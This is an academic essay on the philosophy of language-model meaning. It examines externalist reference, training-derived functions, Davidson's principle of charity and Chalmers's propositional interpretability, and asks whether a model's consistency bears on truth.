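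A language model could have learned "Peano" from the same sentence that Luke read. Its training data are strings of symbols, but their history connects them to people and places. If the model belongs to the linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen have no decisive argument that it belongs, but they regard its ordinary use of language as some evidence that it does.

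On this theory, a model can refer to a city without tracking the truth about it. A model that always calls Sydney the capital of Australia says something false about Sydney, just as Luke says something false about Peano. If it calls Canberra the capital in one conversation and denies that it is the capital in the next, both answers are about Canberra, so whether its answers agree doesn't affect what its names refer to.

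Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention. According to Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, a person who hears a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention would be very slight, no more than a general intention to take part in a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it. The disagreement is therefore about what it takes to have an intention.

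Another objection concerns names that many people share. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that an AI system's name refers to the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a model that gives a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If the famous boxer is the main source of the model's single vector for "Muhammad", the name will refer to the boxer instead of the customer. The objection again assumes a single vector, but by the time the model produces the score, the vector for the name can reflect the customer's account details.

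They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If the two languages had identical statistics, a model would learn the same weights from either, so its outputs do not seem to depend on meaning. An externalist can accept this example, because speakers on Earth and Twin Earth also produce the same sentences about "water" and mean different things by them. The example shows that meaning is not entirely inside the model, and externalists believe the same about people.

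Baggio and Murphy object, more seriously, that the theory covers few words. It suits names and words for natural substances such as water. But a language model has no location for "here" to refer to and no obvious group to call "us", and the history of "democracy" does not lead back to an object. Even "Canberra is the capital of Australia" raises this problem, because "the capital of" describes a status that depends on a country's institutions. An externalist history of "Canberra" and "Australia" therefore explains only part of the sentence's truth conditions.

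### Functions that come from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of meaning requires both information and a history of learning or selection. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges, and evolution preserved them because they carry it, so detecting edges is their function. If they fire when there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there. A state with such a function has a standard of correctness, which smoke lacks.

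Language models learn about the world through human writers, but this is not a special problem for them, because most people have also learned about enriched uranium only from others. The difficulty is that a model's function in pretraining is to predict tokens. An error is a wrong token, so a model that correctly predicts a false sentence has done exactly what its training rewarded.

Training with human feedback introduces a different standard, because raters judge answers partly for truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives a model the function of producing factually correct statements, so that when it calls Sydney the capital of Australia, it misrepresents the world. A model can have this function without being highly accurate. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, and those reactions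 still misrepresent the animals' surroundings. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that examples in a prompt, or even pretraining on records of games, could create such functions in limited domains.

Raters may reward what they believe instead of what is true, a weakness that Hofweber and colleagues concede. If training has reinforced "Sydney" for this reason, we could say that the model's function is to state the truth and it fails, or that its function is to agree with raters and it succeeds. The rewards are the same either way. Developers' instructions to reward truthfulness support the first description, but then the standard comes partly from human intentions, as it does for the thermometer.

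On this account, consistency is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaning. It is not sufficient because majority-vote training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, even when its answers are all wrong. Such training cannot by itself give a model the function of stating facts, although it need not remove that function if the model acquired it in another way. Consistency is not necessary because a model with that function can contradict itself and still represent the world, although at least one of the contradictory statements fails to fulfil the function.

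### Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave consistency a larger role. He imagined an interpreter who has to work out a speaker's language without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of what the speaker believes, a task he called radical interpretation. Suppose the speaker says "Piove" whenever it starts to rain. The word might mean "It is raining" and the speaker is right, or it might mean "It is snowing" and the speaker keeps making the same mistake. The interpreter has to assume something about the speaker's beliefs to work out what the word means, and vice versa.

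Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which has two parts, both quoted in Mácha's *Language Without Propositions* (2026). Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter looks for a degree of logical consistency in what the speaker thinks. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would in similar circumstances. Davidson argued that if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely consistent and true, we have no reason to say that it has beliefs or says anything.

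He concluded that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. In outline, the argument runs:

1. What a speaker believes and means is what an interpreter with enough evidence could work out.
2. For the simplest sentences, the interpreter works this out from the circumstances that regularly cause the speaker to accept them.
3. Those circumstances therefore supply the truth conditions, so the speaker is usually right when accepting such sentences.
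4. Other beliefs get their content from connections with these, so a speaker cannot be wrong about nearly everything.

Davidson's argument makes a degree of consistency necessary for meaning, but consistency is not sufficient without causes in a shared world. The argument may seem to answer the sceptic about language models, because it holds that beliefs must be largely coherent to be beliefs and that they are mostly true, so coherence would come with truth. But the claim that beliefs are mostly true relies on causes. An interpreter who used only coherence could take "Piove" ("It's raining") to be about snow, or about the weather in another city, and adjust the meanings of other sentences until everything fitted together. The rain rules out these interpretations because speaker and interpreter are both responding to it.

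Davidson also rejected the idea that different minds could organise experience into separate worlds that nobody else could understand. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, applies this to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi's proposal that a language model builds a self-contained world from relations among its own representations. Denson doubts that we can make sense of such a world and argues that a model's words concern the one world that people share. If Denson is right, a model cannot have a private kind of truth that consists in agreement with itself.

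Applying Davidson's method to a language model requires choosing which causes count. Text directly causes a model to accept "Canberra is the capital of Australia", but people wrote that text, and the city itself is among the causes of what they wrote. An interpreter who considers only the text may conclude, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, that the model's states are about tokens, while one who traces the causes back to the city can take them to be about Canberra. Davidson's method favours causes that speaker and interpreter share, and a model trained only on text shares the city with us only indirectly, through what people have written. Even if the method works, it shows only that most of the model's beliefs are true. A particular belief could still be false, just as a person who is right about most things in Australia can still think that Sydney is the capital.

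### Propositions inside a model

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a research programme for AI called propositional interpretability, which Mácha discusses in detail. It aims to explain what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia or considering this probable. Finding internal features for "Canberra", "capital" and "Australia" is not enough, because the same three features could be active whether the model accepts the claim, rejects it or is only processing a question about it.

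Chalmers follows Lewis's version of radical interpretation, which starts from all the physical facts about a system, not just its behaviour. This suits language models because researchers can record every activation. Attitudes in Chalmers's sense do not require consciousness. He thinks predicting text well may require mostly true beliefs, and adds that post-training rewards truth, though imperfectly. He also thinks consistently correct answers on many subjects suggest true beliefs. Consistency is then part of the evidence for a belief, but it is not sufficient because the answers must also be correct.

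Mácha rejects this optimism. Logical consistency is a relation between propositions, and on his view current models have no proper representation of propositions. They have only coherence among tokens, a tendency to put words together the way people do. Even if the coherence theory of truth were correct, their outputs could not be true in its sense, because there would be no propositions to cohere. He therefore considers coherence among tokens irrelevant to truth. Consistency among propositions would be necessary for truth but not sufficient.

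Mácha argues that models hallucinate too much for the principle of charity to apply, but this does not fit measurements of recent models. The best model in the exam by Kelly and colleagues answered nearly every question correctly, and the most coherent models in Potash's experiment gave probabilities close to those implied by their other answers. An interpreter could easily treat such answers as largely true and consistent.

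Chalmers replies to such worries that people give many wrong answers too. Mácha answers that human mistakes occur within a system of beliefs that can justify one another, whereas a model produces true and false statements by the same process. But human brains may also produce true and false beliefs by the same process, and Davidson's interpreter needs only a pattern in which the speaker accepts mostly true and consistent sentences. Whether a model has propositions is a separate question that depends on what counts as a proposition.

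According to Mácha, a proposition in a model would have to be a distinct unit that can combine with others. It must also have a definite truth value or probability, someone must be able to find and change it without disturbing others, and training or design must link it to a state of affairs that can be checked.

Studies of internal states provide some evidence that models meet the first condition. In the middle layers of one Llama model, truth directions separated true statements from false ones whether or not they contained "not", so the separation depended on the whole statement and not only on which words belong together. Mácha accepts that researchers have found directions associated with truth and that models represent simple propositions in a form distributed over many vectors, so the claim that models have no propositions becomes a claim that they have no separate ones. He also holds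 that the middle layers acquire their propositional content in post-training. However, *Represented but misread* found nearly perfect separation of true and false negated statements in two models that had not been post-trained.

The evidence on the second condition favours Mácha. When researchers corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to Windhoek, it became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. That is a defect, but complete independence would be one too, because someone who learns that Canberra is Australia's capital should also stop believing that Sydney is. Mácha suggests giving each simple proposition its own vector, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's early view that the simplest propositions are independent of one another. Fully independent propositions could not represent the fact that Canberra and Sydney exclude each other, so Mácha leaves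 such connections to a higher level of the system. Wittgenstein himself gave up the idea that the simplest propositions are independent after he noticed that even simple statements about degrees of a quality can exclude one another.

Probes cannot show that a model meets the third condition, because an internal state's link to a state of affairs depends on how the internal state came about. Coelho Mollo and Millière try to establish this link by appealing to causes and functions. Mácha considers attempts to ground individual words futile, since a model could combine properly grounded words into a false sentence. That possibility is a good reason not to expect grounding to prevent hallucination, but it doesn't show that grounded words lack meaning, because false sentences, such as Luke's about Peano, also have truth conditions.
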